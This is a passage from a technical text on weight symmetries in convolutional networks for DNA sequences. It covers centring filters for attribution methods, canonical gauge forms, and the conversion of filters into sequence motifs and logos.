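because the bracket is always 1. The change is the same for every sequence and every place in it, so subtracting $\sum_j \delta_j$ from the bias restores the original output. It doesn't matter whether a ReLU, a GELU or something else follows.

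A filter of length $L$ has $4L$ weights, but each position has one free constant, so only $3L$ numbers besides the bias are meaningful, namely three differences between letters at each position. Posfai and colleagues also count $L$ gauge freedoms for any model that adds up one contribution per letter, and cite a companion proof that there are no others. A protein filter, with 20 amino acids, has $20L$ weights and $19L$ meaningful numbers besides the bias. These counts apply to the sum $z$ and exclude any accidental symmetries that a following ReLU adds.

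If a layer has no bias but is followed by batch normalisation, the mean that the normalisation subtracts rises by $\sum_j \delta_j$, which cancels the shift. The ε term introduces no error because the variance stays the same. If the layer has neither a bias nor a normalisation, the constants must sum to zero to leave the function unchanged, so only $L-1$ of them can be chosen freely.

### A filter with three positions

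Suppose training has produced this filter, with a bias of −3:

| Position | A | C | G | T | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In a heat map, the filter would seem to look mainly for an A at position 1, and position 2 would seem to count against almost any sequence. Subtracting each position's mean gives different weights:

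| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The three means add up to 2, so the bias becomes −3 + 2 = −1. The largest weight is now the one for G at position 2, which was zero before. Yet the sequence AGT gives 6 + 0 + 2 − 3 = 5 with the first filter and 2 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 5 with the second, and CAC gives −5 with both.

### What the constants do to importance scores

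Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, recommend subtracting the mean in this way before applying DeepLIFT, their method for scoring how much each input contributes to a network's output. They state the rule for any group of inputs $x_i$ that always sums to a constant $c$. If μ is the mean of the group's weights, the new weights are $w_i - \mu$ and the new bias is $b + c\mu$:

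$$\sum_i (w_i - \mu)\,x_i + b + c\mu = \sum_i w_i x_i - \mu c + b + c\mu = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

Their printed derivation starts with the normalised weight instead of the original weight, so anyone who copies that line into code will subtract the mean twice. A DNA filter has one such group at each position, each with $c = 1$ and its own μ. The algebra works for any μ, so using the mean is a choice of canonical form.

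DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference input. In a linear unit, each input's contribution is its weight times its difference from the reference. If the reference is all zeros, the score of the letter at each position is its weight. For AGT, the filter as trained gives the scores 6, 0 and 2, and the centred filter gives 2, 3 and 1. Centring therefore moves position 2 from contributing nothing to contributing most. The ranking changed because centring added a different constant at each position, whereas equal constants would have shifted all three scores by the same amount.

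Centring also makes a filter's output on the all-zeros reference equal to its average output over all 64 three-letter sequences. This output is the filter's bias, which is −1 after centring. The original bias of −3 has no such interpretation.

In Shrikumar and colleagues' test, a network had to recognise sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT, applied after centring, highlighted both patterns, while the gradient multiplied by the input missed GATA. The two methods also treat inactive units differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the centring contributed.

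*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses another reference for DNA, in which each position holds the background frequencies of the letters (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 in the paper's simulation). The input and the reference both sum to 1 at each position, so their differences sum to zero and the constants cancel. At position 1 of AGT, the four channels' contributions add up to 1.9 for both versions of the filter. The constants cancel only when all four channels are added up, and the A channel alone scores 4.2 with the original weights and 1.4 with the centred ones. They also may not cancel if positive and negative contributions go through the first activation separately, as in the paper's RevealCancel rule, because a constant can change a contribution's sign.

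The same constants appear in input gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each of the four numbers at a position. Increasing all four together gives an input that encodes no sequence, so the mean of the four gradients is irrelevant to real DNA. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, subtract that mean at each position. If the first convolution is the only layer that reads the sequence, and it has no padding, centring all its filters has the same effect. The later layers still receive the same values. The gradient at each position is a weighted sum of first-layer weights, so removing the means of those weights removes the mean of the gradient.

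Majdandzic and colleagues used the angle between the gradient and the directions that leave the sum of the four inputs unchanged to measure the size of the irrelevant part. The angle exceeded 30° in about 20–40% of positions and 60° in about 5–15%. Above 60°, the irrelevant part is more than 1.7 times as large as the rest. On synthetic sequences with known motifs, subtracting the mean consistently brought the score maps closer to the truth. The correction removes only this source of noise. Methods that substitute one letter for another and rerun the network don't need it, because they use only valid sequences.

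### Where the constants come from

The constants in a trained filter may be left over from its random starting weights. Adding δ to the four weights at position $j$ and subtracting δ from the bias doesn't change the training loss $\mathcal{L}$, so

$$\sum_a \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_a(j)} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b}.$$

Under plain gradient descent, the sum of the four weights at each position therefore changes by the same amount as the bias, so the difference between any two positions' sums stays constant. In the example, the first two sums are 16 and −12, and their difference of 28 would have been the same before training began.

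Majdandzic and colleagues found that larger starting weights led to larger irrelevant gradients, which fits this derivation. The derivation doesn't hold exactly for their networks, because they were trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

A penalty on squared weights affects the constants. If it excludes the bias, it is smallest, among equivalent filters, when the weights at each position sum to zero. If it includes the bias, it is smallest when the sum at every position equals the bias, a form that Posfai and colleagues call the Euclidean gauge. With a weak penalty, training may end before the filter reaches the form that minimizes it. Majdandzic and colleagues used a penalty with a strength of only 10⁻⁶, and the large angles remained.

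### Choosing the constants

Several of the usual canonical forms follow from one rule, which assigns a probability $\pi_a(j)$ to each letter at each position, subtracts the weighted mean $\sum_a \pi_a(j) W_a(j)$ from the four weights there, and adds it to the bias. Posfai and colleagues call the resulting forms hierarchical gauges. The bias is then the average output over sequences whose letters are drawn independently with these probabilities, and each weight is the average change in output from putting its letter at its position.

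Equal probabilities give the zero-sum form used above. If one letter at each position has probability 1, these letters spell out a reference sequence, and every weight is the effect of a single mutation. Here is the example filter in five forms, with the weights at position 1 in the order A, C, G, T:

| Form | Position 1 | Bias | Meaning of a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | (2, −1, 0, −1) | −1 | Effect compared with the average of the four letters |
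| Background frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | (1.9, −1.1, −0.1, −1.1) | −0.9 | Effect compared with a random letter from the background |
| Reference sequence CGA | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | Effect of mutating the reference to this letter |
| Maximum | (0, −3, −2, −3) | 5 | Loss compared with the best letter |
| Euclidean | (1.86, −1.14, −0.14, −1.14) | −0.57 | No simple meaning; has the smallest sum of squares |

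The weight for A minus the weight for C is 3 in every row, but the signs of the weights change from row to row. C has a negative weight in four of the forms and zero weight in the form that uses CGA as its reference.

The zero-sum form suits a general picture of a filter because it treats all letters alike. The background form is better when some letters are much more common than others, and it is also useful for turning a filter into a sequence motif. The reference form is the natural one for studying mutations in a particular gene. Comparing weights from two filters in this form makes little sense unless both use the same reference.

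The maximum form has a similar problem, because the letter with weight zero depends on the filter. If one filter prefers A and another prefers G, their weights for T measure losses relative to different letters. Posfai and colleagues point out that the difference between two sets of weights in a linear gauge is also in that gauge, which isn't true of the maximum form.

Converting a single filter to any of these forms takes a few lines of code. Models that also assign effects to pairs or larger groups of letters have many more gauge freedoms. Martí-Gómez and colleagues wrote GaugeFixer for these models, a Python package that can handle millions of parameters in seconds. They applied it to a model of how nine letters upstream of a bacterial gene affect its translation. When they fixed the motif AGGAG at one position and let the other letters vary at random, the constant term became the average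 activity of all sequences with the motif there. This average was highest when the motif started 12 or 11 letters before the start codon, and much lower when it started 9 letters before.

GaugeFixer works only on models that are linear in their parameters. To use it on a deep network, one must first run the network on every possible sequence and treat the list of outputs as the model. There are 4⁹ = 262,144 sequences of nine letters. For 15 letters, the length of the filters in Shrikumar and colleagues' DNA network, there are more than a billion sequences, and the model would have 5¹⁵ ≈ 30 billion parameters.

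### Inputs that do not sum to 1

The derivation depends on the four inputs at each position summing to 1, and DNA networks often break this condition at the ends of the sequence. Many convolutional layers pad the input with zeros so that the output is as long as the input. A window that extends past the end of the sequence then contains four zeros at each padded position.

When the first position of the example filter lies in the padding before a sequence that starts with GT, the filter as trained gives 0 + 0 + 2 − 3 = −1, and the centred filter gives 0 + 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. These outputs differ by 4, the mean that centring removed from position 1. After a ReLU, they become 0 and 3.

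With an odd filter length $L$ and $(L-1)/2$ zeros at each end, only one of the $L$ constants remains free. When only position 1 lies in the padding, the output changes by $-\delta_1$, so $\delta_1$ must be zero. When positions 1 and 2 both lie in the padding, the output changes by $-(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$, so $\delta_2$ must be zero too. Repeating the argument from both ends leaves only the constant at the middle position free, because that position never lies in the padding. For a filter of length 15 on a sequence of 200 letters, centring changes up to 14 of the 200 outputs. The centred weights still describe the filter's preferences away from the ends, but loading them back into the network can change its predictions.

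Unknown letters, usually written N, cause the same problem anywhere in the sequence if the coding represents them as four zeros. In the example filter as trained, an N at position 1 contributes 0, which is less than any real letter contributes there. In the centred filter, N also contributes 0, but there 0 is the average of the four letters' contributions. If the coding instead represents N as four values of 0.25, the inputs still sum to 1 and the two filters agree.

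In deeper layers, the inputs are the activations of earlier filters, and their sum normally varies from place to place. The constants there are part of the function, so centring changes it. A layer that directly reads the output of a layer normalisation is an exception, because the standardised values $\hat h_c$ sum to zero across the channels. The normalisation's output is $\gamma_c \hat h_c + \beta_c$. At any cell of a kernel, one can add $\delta/\gamma_c$ to the weight on each channel $c$, provided no γ is zero, and the output changes by

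$$\sum_c \frac{\delta}{\gamma_c}\big(\gamma_c \hat h_c + \beta_c\big) = \delta \sum_c \frac{\beta_c}{\gamma_c}.$$

This is a fixed number, so the bias can cancel it, again as long as the window doesn't reach into zero padding. The constants to add are the same for every channel only if all the γ are equal, so subtracting the plain mean is generally the wrong correction here.

### Why image kernels are different

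Adding δ to every weight of an image kernel $K$ changes its output to

$$\sum_u \big(K(u) + \delta\big)\,x(p+u) = \sum_u K(u)\,x(p+u) + \delta \sum_u x(p+u).$$

Adding a constant δ to every weight in a filter adds δ times the sum of the pixels under the window to the output. A bias is one fixed number, so it can cancel this extra term only if the sum is the same at every position.

Adding δ = 1 to every weight of a 3×3 filter increases its output by the sum of the nine pixels in the window. The increase is 0.9 in a dark area where every pixel is 0.1, and 8.1 in a bright area where every pixel is 0.9. A bias of −0.9 cancels the increase in the dark area but leaves 7.2 in the bright one. A Sobel kernel originally gives zero in both areas because its weights sum to zero, but after this change it responds to brightness as well as to edges.

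Natural images could satisfy the condition only if they were extremely regular. In one dimension with a window of three, neighbouring sums would be equal only if $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = x_2 + x_3 + x_4$, which gives $x_4 = x_1$, so the whole signal would have to repeat every three pixels.

The mean of an image kernel is therefore informative. Multiplied by the number of cells, it gives the response to a uniform patch of brightness 1, which distinguishes a blur from an edge detector. Lindeberg and colleagues argue that bias terms can compensate for the base level of a ConvNeXt kernel, but for the same reason this is not exact. Subtracting the mean from each image kernel before clustering can be a reasonable way to focus on shape, but the clusters are then groups of altered filters.

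Colour images are a closer parallel to DNA, because a filter has three weights at each pixel, for red, green and blue. Adding the same constant to all three weights would be harmless if the pixel's three colour values always summed to the same number, but in an ordinary photograph the sum is larger in bright areas than in dark ones.

### Adding one filter to all the others

Layer normalisation creates another exact freedom, this time in the layer before it. Take an ordinary convolution followed directly by layer normalisation, and choose any set of kernels $K_c$, one for each input channel. Add $K_c$ to the kernel that links input channel $c$ to output channel $o$, for every $o$. Each output channel then gains the same amount,

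$$t(p) = \sum_c \sum_u K_c(u)\,x_c(p+u).$$

The amount $t(p)$ varies across the image but is equal in all channels at any one position. The normalisation subtracts the channels' mean at that position and so removes $t(p)$. The variance doesn't change, so ε causes no error, and the argument holds for every input, including padded ones. The same subtraction removes a constant added to all the biases.

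With 64 input channels, 128 output channels and a 3×3 window, 64 · 9 = 576 of the 73,728 weights are free in this way. A small one-dimensional example shows how this freedom affects the way filters look. Suppose three filters have the weights (3, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 4), whose average is (1, 2). Subtracting the average leaves (2, −1), (0, −1) and (−2, 2). The first filter looked like a lopsided blur and now looks like a difference detector. On the input (2, 1), the original filters give 7, 3 and 2, and subtracting their mean of 4 gives 3, −1 and −2. The new filters give these same values directly.

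Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, use this canonical form to make networks faster. Once the filters sum to zero over the output channels, the mean that layer normalisation would subtract is already zero. They can then replace layer normalisation with RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. On several language models, this shortened running times by 2% to 12% without changing the outputs. For convolutions, the averaging must run over the output channels, separately for each input channel and each cell of the window. The paper states this constraint correctly, but the transformation printed after it doesn't match.

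Guo and colleagues also identify which earlier layers can do the subtraction instead. A ReLU between the convolution and the normalisation prevents this, because it changes $t(p)$ by different amounts in different channels. A residual addition doesn't prevent it, because adding $t(p)$ to one branch adds it to the total. However, the function stays the same only if every layer that uses the total receives it through a layer normalisation.

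A depthwise convolution doesn't have this freedom. Each filter reads a different input channel, so adding the same kernel $K$ to all the filters adds a different term, $K \star x_c$, to each output channel $c$. Adding a common kernel to ConvNeXt's depthwise filters therefore changes the function, even though layer normalisation follows them.

### Adding one vector to all the classes

Many classifiers end in a softmax, which turns a score $y_i$ for each class into the probability $e^{y_i}/\sum_k e^{y_k}$. The scores are usually weighted sums of the last layer's features $h$. Adding the same vector $v$ to every class's weights raises every score by $v \cdot h$, and the common factor $e^{v \cdot h}$ cancels from the fraction:

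$$\frac{e^{y_i + v\cdot h}}{\sum_k e^{y_k + v\cdot h}} = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}.$$

Suppose a feature has the weights 5, 4 and 6 for three classes. An increase in the feature always lowers the probability of the second class, even though all three weights are positive, because it raises the other two scores by more. This is easier to see after subtracting the mean from the weights, which gives 0, −1 and 1.

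Shrikumar and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean over the classes from each feature's weights, so that a feature with equal weights for all classes gets a score of zero. In their 2017 paper, they subtract the mean from the contributions instead, which is equivalent because contributions to the scores are proportional to these weights.

Neither correction applies to a network that predicts several yes-or-no properties, such as whether each of several proteins binds to a DNA sequence. Such networks usually pass each score through its own sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-y})$, so each prediction depends only on its own score. Adding the same vector to all the weights then changes every prediction.

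## Turning a DNA filter into a sequence motif

Biologists usually want to know which DNA sequences a filter responds to, so they convert it into a sequence motif, the format they already use to describe which sequences a protein binds. Transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, each bind to short stretches of DNA that resemble one another, and databases such as JASPAR store these patterns. The two common ways to convert a filter both give results that don't depend on the offsets, but one result depends on the filter's scale and the other on a cutoff the analyst picks.

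### Matrices and logos

A position weight matrix is a table with the probability of each letter at each position of the motif. The positions are assumed to be independent, so the probability of a whole sequence is the product of one entry per position. Vorontsov, Kozin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-platform motif discovery and benchmarking to explore binding specificities*, call this table a position frequency matrix. They reserve "position weight matrix" for a table of scores that are added across positions, where each score is usually the logarithm of the ratio between a letter's probability and its background frequency. Papers on neural networks mostly use "position weight matrix" for the table of probabilities, and the term has that meaning below.

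A sequence logo is a drawing of the matrix, with a stack of letters at each position. The height of the stack is the information at that position, which Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, compute as

$$I_j = 2 + \sum_a P_a(j)\,\log_2 P_a(j).$$

The stack of letters at each position is 2 bits tall if one letter is certain and 0 if all four are equally likely. Each letter takes a share of the height equal to its probability. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the stack is 0.64 bits tall and the first letter takes up 0.45 bits.

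### Counting letters in the fragments that excite a filter

The usual conversion comes from DeepBind, a 2015 network that predicts which sequences a protein binds. It has three steps:

1. Run the filter along many input sequences.
2. Keep the fragments on which its output exceeds some fraction of its maximum.
3. Line these fragments up and count how often each letter occurs at each position.

The counts depend on the weights only through the filter's outputs, which don't change when the bias cancels an offset. Rescaling the filter multiplies its outputs and their maximum by the same factor, so the same fragments pass the threshold.

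This holds only if the code includes the bias. For example, the three-position filter from the last section has a maximum output of 5. With the bias included and a cutoff of 50%, five fragments pass: AGA, AGG, AGT, GGA and GGT. Without the bias, 19 fragments pass with the original weights but only 11 with the centred weights. If all 64 three-letter fragments are equally common, the probability of G at position 2 is then 0.68 with the original weights and 1 with the centred weights.

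There is no agreed cutoff. Koo and Eddy take at most one fragment from each sequence and require an output of at least 70% of the filter's highest possible output. *PlantDeepMeth* (2025) uses 50% of the maximum, *Large-scale data-driven pre-trained DNA models enhance performance across diverse genomics tasks* (2026) uses 80%, and *DeepGeSeq* (2026) uses 90%. *FUN-PROSE* (2023) keeps the fragments with the top 0.5% of outputs and weights each by its output. *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation* (2025) uses at most ten fragments per filter, because a particular fragment of three amino acids has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of appearing at a given place in a random protein sequence.

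The counts also depend on the data as well as the filter. If an A nearly always follows GATA in the input sequences, the logo of a GATA filter will show that A, even if the filter gives all four letters the same weight at that position.

### Calculating the matrix from the weights

Ding, Li and colleagues (2019), in *An exact transformation for CNN kernel enables accurate sequence motif identification*, calculate the matrix from the weights alone, without any input sequences. Choose a number $b > 1$, raise it to the power of each weight, and divide by the sum at that position:

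$$P_a(j) = \frac{b^{W_a(j)}}{S_j}, \qquad S_j = \sum_{a} b^{W_a(j)}.$$

The recipe first reverses the order of the positions, which suits a convolution in the mathematical sense. This step is wrong for PyTorch weights, because PyTorch's convolution layers don't flip the filter. Reversing the positions would turn a GATA filter into ATAG, which also differs from TATC, the sequence on the opposite DNA strand.

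To see why they call the transformation exact, take any fragment with the letters $s_1, \dots, s_L$. The logarithm of its probability under the matrix is

$$\log_b \prod_{j=1}^{L} P_{s_j}(j) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} W_{s_j}(j) - \sum_{j=1}^{L}\log_b S_j.$$

The first sum on the right is the convolution, and the second is the same for every fragment. The log-likelihood and the convolution therefore differ only by a constant, which a bias can absorb. In the three-position example, with $b = e$, the log-likelihood is −1.15 for AGT and −11.15 for CAC, a difference of 10. The filter's outputs for them were 5 and −5, which also differ by 10.

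The proof also lets us interpret the layers that follow. As Ding and colleagues point out, taking the maximum over all positions selects the largest log-probability, and the next layer adds up these log-probabilities with positive or negative weights. If the weight is negative, a clear motif counts against the class the network is predicting.

### What happens to offsets and scale

Adding δ to the four weights at a position multiplies all four powers, and their sum, by $b^{\delta}$. This factor cancels when each power is divided by the sum, so every choice of offsets gives the same matrix. The numbers $\log_b P_a(j)$ are another canonical form of the filter, in which the powers of $b$ at each position sum to 1.

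The scale doesn't cancel. Since

$$b^{\alpha W} = (b^{\alpha})^{W},$$

multiplying the filter by α has the same effect as replacing $b$ by $b^{\alpha}$. One filter therefore yields infinitely many matrices, from nearly uniform ones when $b$ is close to 1 to nearly certain ones when $b$ is large. Suppose the weights at one position are (2, 0, 0, 0) and $b = e$:

| Filter multiplied by | Probability of the first letter | Information | Height of the first letter in the logo |
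|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.17 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.68 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.62 bits | 1.54 bits |

All three filters can belong to networks that compute the same function, if a ReLU follows and the next layer compensates. Yet the first letter is 19 times as tall in the last logo as in the first. Changing $b$ does not affect the order of the letters at each position or the proportions between log-ratios. In the three-position filter, for example, the ratio of $\log(P_A/P_C)$ at position 1 to $\log(P_G/P_A)$ at position 2 is always 3:4.

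Here is that filter under both methods, with the letters in the order A, C, G, T:

| Method | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, cutoff 50% | (0.60, 0, 0.40, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.40, 0, 0.20, 0.40) | 3.5 bits |
| Counting, cutoff 70% | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.33) | 4.4 bits |
| Counting, cutoff 90% | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.50, 0, 0, 0.50) | 5.0 bits |
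| Exact, $b = e$ | (0.81, 0.04, 0.11, 0.04) | (0.02, 0.02, 0.95, 0.02) | (0.41, 0.02, 0.15, 0.41) | 3.1 bits |
| Exact, $b = \sqrt{e}$ | (0.55, 0.12, 0.20, 0.12) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.71, 0.10) | (0.35, 0.08, 0.21, 0.35) | 1.2 bits |

The information content of a logo is therefore a poor measure of a filter's quality, because it depends partly on the cutoff or base the analyst chooses. It was also a poor measure in a study of motifs that didn't come from networks, where Vorontsov and colleagues compared matrices for hundreds of human transcription factors across five types of experiment. Information content did not correlate with how well a matrix predicted binding, and many matrices with low information content predicted it well.

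If batch normalisation follows the convolution, the analyst should fold it into the filter before using the formula. Otherwise, a negative γ produces a motif of the letters that *lower* the channel's output.

Ding and colleagues suggest choosing $b$ from biological knowledge or by maximum likelihood. The maximum-likelihood method takes the highest-scoring fragment of each input sequence and finds the $b$ that makes these fragments most probable. Suppose every position of a filter has the weight 2 for one letter and 0 for the rest, and the favoured letters make up 70% of the letters in the best fragments. The best $b$ is then √7 ≈ 2.65, which gives each favoured letter a probability of 0.7. Doubling the weights changes the best $b$ to about 1.63 and leaves the matrix unchanged. Fitting $b$ this way removes the dependence on scale, but the conversion then depends on the data again. Each filter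 also needs its own $b$, because with one $b$ for the whole layer, rescaling a single filter still changes that filter's matrix.

The formula also assumes that the four letters are equally common in the background. A position with four equal weights has no effect on the filter's preferences, yet the formula gives each letter 25% there, even in a genome that is 60% A and T. For the weights to measure preferences relative to background frequencies $\pi_a$, one should multiply each power by $\pi_a$ before normalising. With frequencies of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the weights (2, 0, 0, 0) give the first letter a probability of 0.76 instead of 0.71.

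Some applied work has converted weights directly. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* (2020) used a "softmax-like operation", which is equivalent to the exact formula with $b = e$, and found the motifs of four well-known transcription factors, CTCF, SOX9, OCT4 and KLF4. *Interpretation of convolutional neural networks reveals crucial sequence features involving in transcription* (2022) used an adjusted version of the transformation on networks trained on cotton genes. All of the 2025 and 2026 papers above count fragments instead. Counting has the advantage of also working on deeper layers, as long as one can trace which stretch of DNA produced each output. The exact formula needs one-hot inputs, so it works only for filters that read the sequence directly.

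### Can the matrix replace the filter?

Ding and colleagues tested both conversions by replacing the convolution's output with the log-likelihood from the matrix and measuring how well the network still worked.

They began with simulated data. For each motif in JASPAR and in Rfam, a database of RNA families in which folded structure matters as well as sequence, they generated sequences with and without the motif and trained a network to tell them apart. They then compared the two kinds of matrix by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On the Rfam motifs, the exact matrices were better by 0.046 on average. On the JASPAR motifs, the difference was only about 0.001, which was statistically significant because there were many motifs but too small to matter in practice.

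Next they took the 461 published DeepBind models, each trained on the binding data of one protein, and measured how closely the modified models reproduced the original outputs. The exact matrices came closer. The last test was a network that predicts which laboratory built a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from its sequence alone. It had 64,149 plasmids and 1,366 possible labels:

| Version of the plasmid classifier | Validation accuracy |
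|---|---|
| Original filters | 47.49% |
| Exact matrices | 47.34% |
| Matrices from counting | 1.61% |

The last two rows differ greatly in accuracy, but the later layers' weights were set differently for each. For the exact matrices, Ding and colleagues calculated these weights from the original ones, using the constant in the proof. No such formula exists for the counted matrices, so they retrained the later layers by gradient descent. The 47.34% is mainly a check on the code, because the algebra guarantees the original accuracy apart from numerical error and windows that extend past the end of a sequence. The 1.61% may be low because the counted matrices lost information that the classifier needs, because the retraining went badly, or both.

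The conversion certainly loses some information. In the table for the three-position filter, the matrix with a 70% cutoff gives probability zero to both CAC and GGA, although the filter's outputs for them are −5 and 3. Both log-likelihoods are minus infinity unless one adds a small number to every count. We don't know how much of the drop to 1.61% comes from losses like this. A fairer test would retrain the later layers for both kinds of matrix from the same starting point. The simulations came closer to this, since gradient descent fitted the later layers there too, and they showed a much smaller advantage.

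The plasmid result shows that a counted matrix can be a very bad substitute for the filter. The matrix could still be a useful summary of the sequences that activate the filter most, which is how most papers use it. Ding and colleagues conclude from the result that counting doesn't always recover the true motif, but nobody knows the true motifs in this task, or whether the classifier relies on motifs at all.

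### Filters that hold only part of a motif

An exact matrix is exact about the filter, and the filter may contain only a fragment of what the network has learned. Koo and Eddy showed how much this depends on the network's architecture. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters, placed between one and five motifs in each, and trained networks to report which of 12 transcription factors had a motif there. The networks had 30 first-layer filters of length 19, and differed in the width of the max-pooling that followed. A second pooling step compensated, so that the last layers always received the same number of inputs. Koo and Eddy then converted the filters by counting and searched for matches in JASPAR:

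| Pooling width | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a motif in the data | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 24% | 0.7% | 0.972 |
| 4 | 45% | 13% | 0.955 |
| 10 | 99% | 97% | 0.964 |
| 25 | 99% | 98% | 0.973 |
| 100 | 89% | 88% | 0.958 |

The networks with pooling widths 1 and 25 performed equally well, but only the one with width 25 had readable filters. This is because later layers can assemble a motif from parts if they receive the positions of those parts. Suppose one filter responds to CAC and another to GTG. With narrow pooling, the second layer receives the positions of the two parts precisely enough to distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC. If each pooled value covers 20 letters, the order is lost, and the network can succeed only if a single filter recognises the whole motif.

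Two further experiments support this. In the network without pooling, 85% of the second-layer filters matched a motif in the data, so the network did learn whole motifs, but in its second layer. When the second layer's filters were only one position wide, so that they couldn't combine neighbouring parts, about 75% of the first-layer filters matched a motif even with a pooling width of 2.

If one filter detects CAC and another detects GTG, no canonical form will turn them into a single filter for CACGTG, because reordering and rescaling cannot merge filters. To find the whole motif, an analyst has to look at a deeper layer or at the network's response to complete sequences.

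The table also shows that without pooling, 24% of the filters resembled some known motif, but almost none of these motifs were in the data. A match in the JASPAR database is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned that motif. A filter without a match may still represent part of a real motif.

On real binding data, wide pooling again made the filters easier to read. The share of filters that matched the motif of a relevant transcription factor rose from 2% without pooling to 75% with a pooling width of 25. The area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of accuracy that suits rare positives, fell from 0.626 to 0.580, but rose to 0.637 when the wide-pooling network had 120 filters instead of 30. If each filter has to hold a whole motif, the number of filters limits how many motifs the network can detect.

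### Networks with readable filters

Besides wide pooling, constraining the weights during training can make filters readable. *Interpretable Convolution Methods for Learning Genomic Sequence Motifs* (2018) criticises the counting method for discarding the weights, and notes that many filters in a layer learn the same motif, often in shifted form. If the weights at each position must be logarithms of probabilities, the trained filter is already a motif.

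For a layer with a bias and no zero padding, this constraint doesn't limit which functions the network can compute, although it may change which one training finds. Suitable offsets make any filter satisfy it, so the constraint only selects one of many equivalent sets of weights. For the same reason, it doesn't ensure that a filter learns a whole motif. A matrix for CAC, which is only part of the motif CACGTG, satisfies the constraint just as the full matrix does.

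Replacing the first ReLU with an exponential function has a stronger effect. Writing β for the filter's bias, the proof above gives

$$\exp\Big(\beta + \sum_j W_{s_j}(j)\Big) = e^{\beta}\,\prod_j S_j \,\cdot\, \prod_j P_{s_j}(j) \qquad (b = e).$$

The channel's output is now proportional to the probability of the fragment under the exact matrix with base $e$. Rescaling the filter also now changes the network's function, because doubling the filter squares the exponential of its weighted sum, and no factor in the next layer can undo that. The activation function therefore in effect fixes $b$ at $e$. If batch normalisation comes before the exponential, this applies to the folded weights.

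*ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) uses exponential activations because earlier work found that they improve the motifs in the filters. Its network consists of separate units, each with a single filter of length 19 and a few small layers of its own, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. No layer can combine two filters before that sum, so training strongly favors filters that each learn a complete motif. In one test, the 50 transcription factors had 33 distinct types of motif, and ExplaiNN recovered 19 of these types with 100 units and 21 with 300. DanQ, a more complex network, recovered 19 when its filters were converted to motifs by counting.

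A unit's weight in the final sum doesn't measure its importance. Some units with a transcription factor's motif had negative weights for that factor, but they were hardly active, so the weights made no difference. Novakovsky and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the unit's output. Rescaling the unit also leaves this product unchanged, because the weight is divided by the same number that multiplies the output.

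The drawback of this design is that the effect of one motif can't depend on the presence of a different one. On data from fruit-fly enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes, ExplaiNN's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the measurements for one class of enhancers and 0.71 for another. DeepSTARR, an ordinary deep convolutional network, reached 0.68 and 0.74. In artificial sequences, DeepSTARR's output changed when the researchers moved two different motifs closer together, but ExplaiNN's did not.

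Filters can also be set from known motifs. Novakovsky and colleagues did this with JASPAR motifs and trained only the other layers to predict which regions of DNA are accessible in mouse immune cells. Even with 1,492 units, this network performed much worse than one with 300 units trained from scratch. They suspect that many of the motifs were irrelevant to immune cells. Their conversion may also have contributed, because they subtracted 0.25 from each probability, whereas reversing the exact method requires taking logarithms. For probabilities of 0.89, 0.09 and 0.01, subtraction leaves the gap between the first two ten times as large as the gap between the last two, while logarithms make the gaps almost equal.

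When the filters were also trained, accuracy improved greatly, but more than 35% of them no longer resembled the motifs they had started from. One filter started as the TFAP2C motif and became the motif of EBF1, which is important in B cells. A filter's original label may therefore be wrong after training.

A readable filter isn't necessarily the best source of a motif. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) cites work in which deep networks were far better at discovering motifs than traditional statistical methods. But when Vorontsov and colleagues compared ten tools, including ExplaiNN, nearly half of the top-ranked matrices came from Dimont, an older program that isn't a neural network. The comparison scored only the matrices, so it didn't measure how well the networks themselves predict binding.

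## Drawing filters and judging their size

A picture of an image filter has no fixed unit, unlike a sequence logo, where the height of a letter is measured in bits. The person drawing the filter must choose which weights share a colour scale, which colour stands for zero, and whether to draw the raw weights or the folded ones, which include the batch normalisation. These choices can change how a layer looks as much as training does.

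### One colour scale per kernel, per filter or per layer

Suppose two filters, A and B, read two input channels, and the largest weight of each kernel in absolute value is as follows:

| | Kernel on channel 1 | Kernel on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Filter B | 0.04 | 0.04 |

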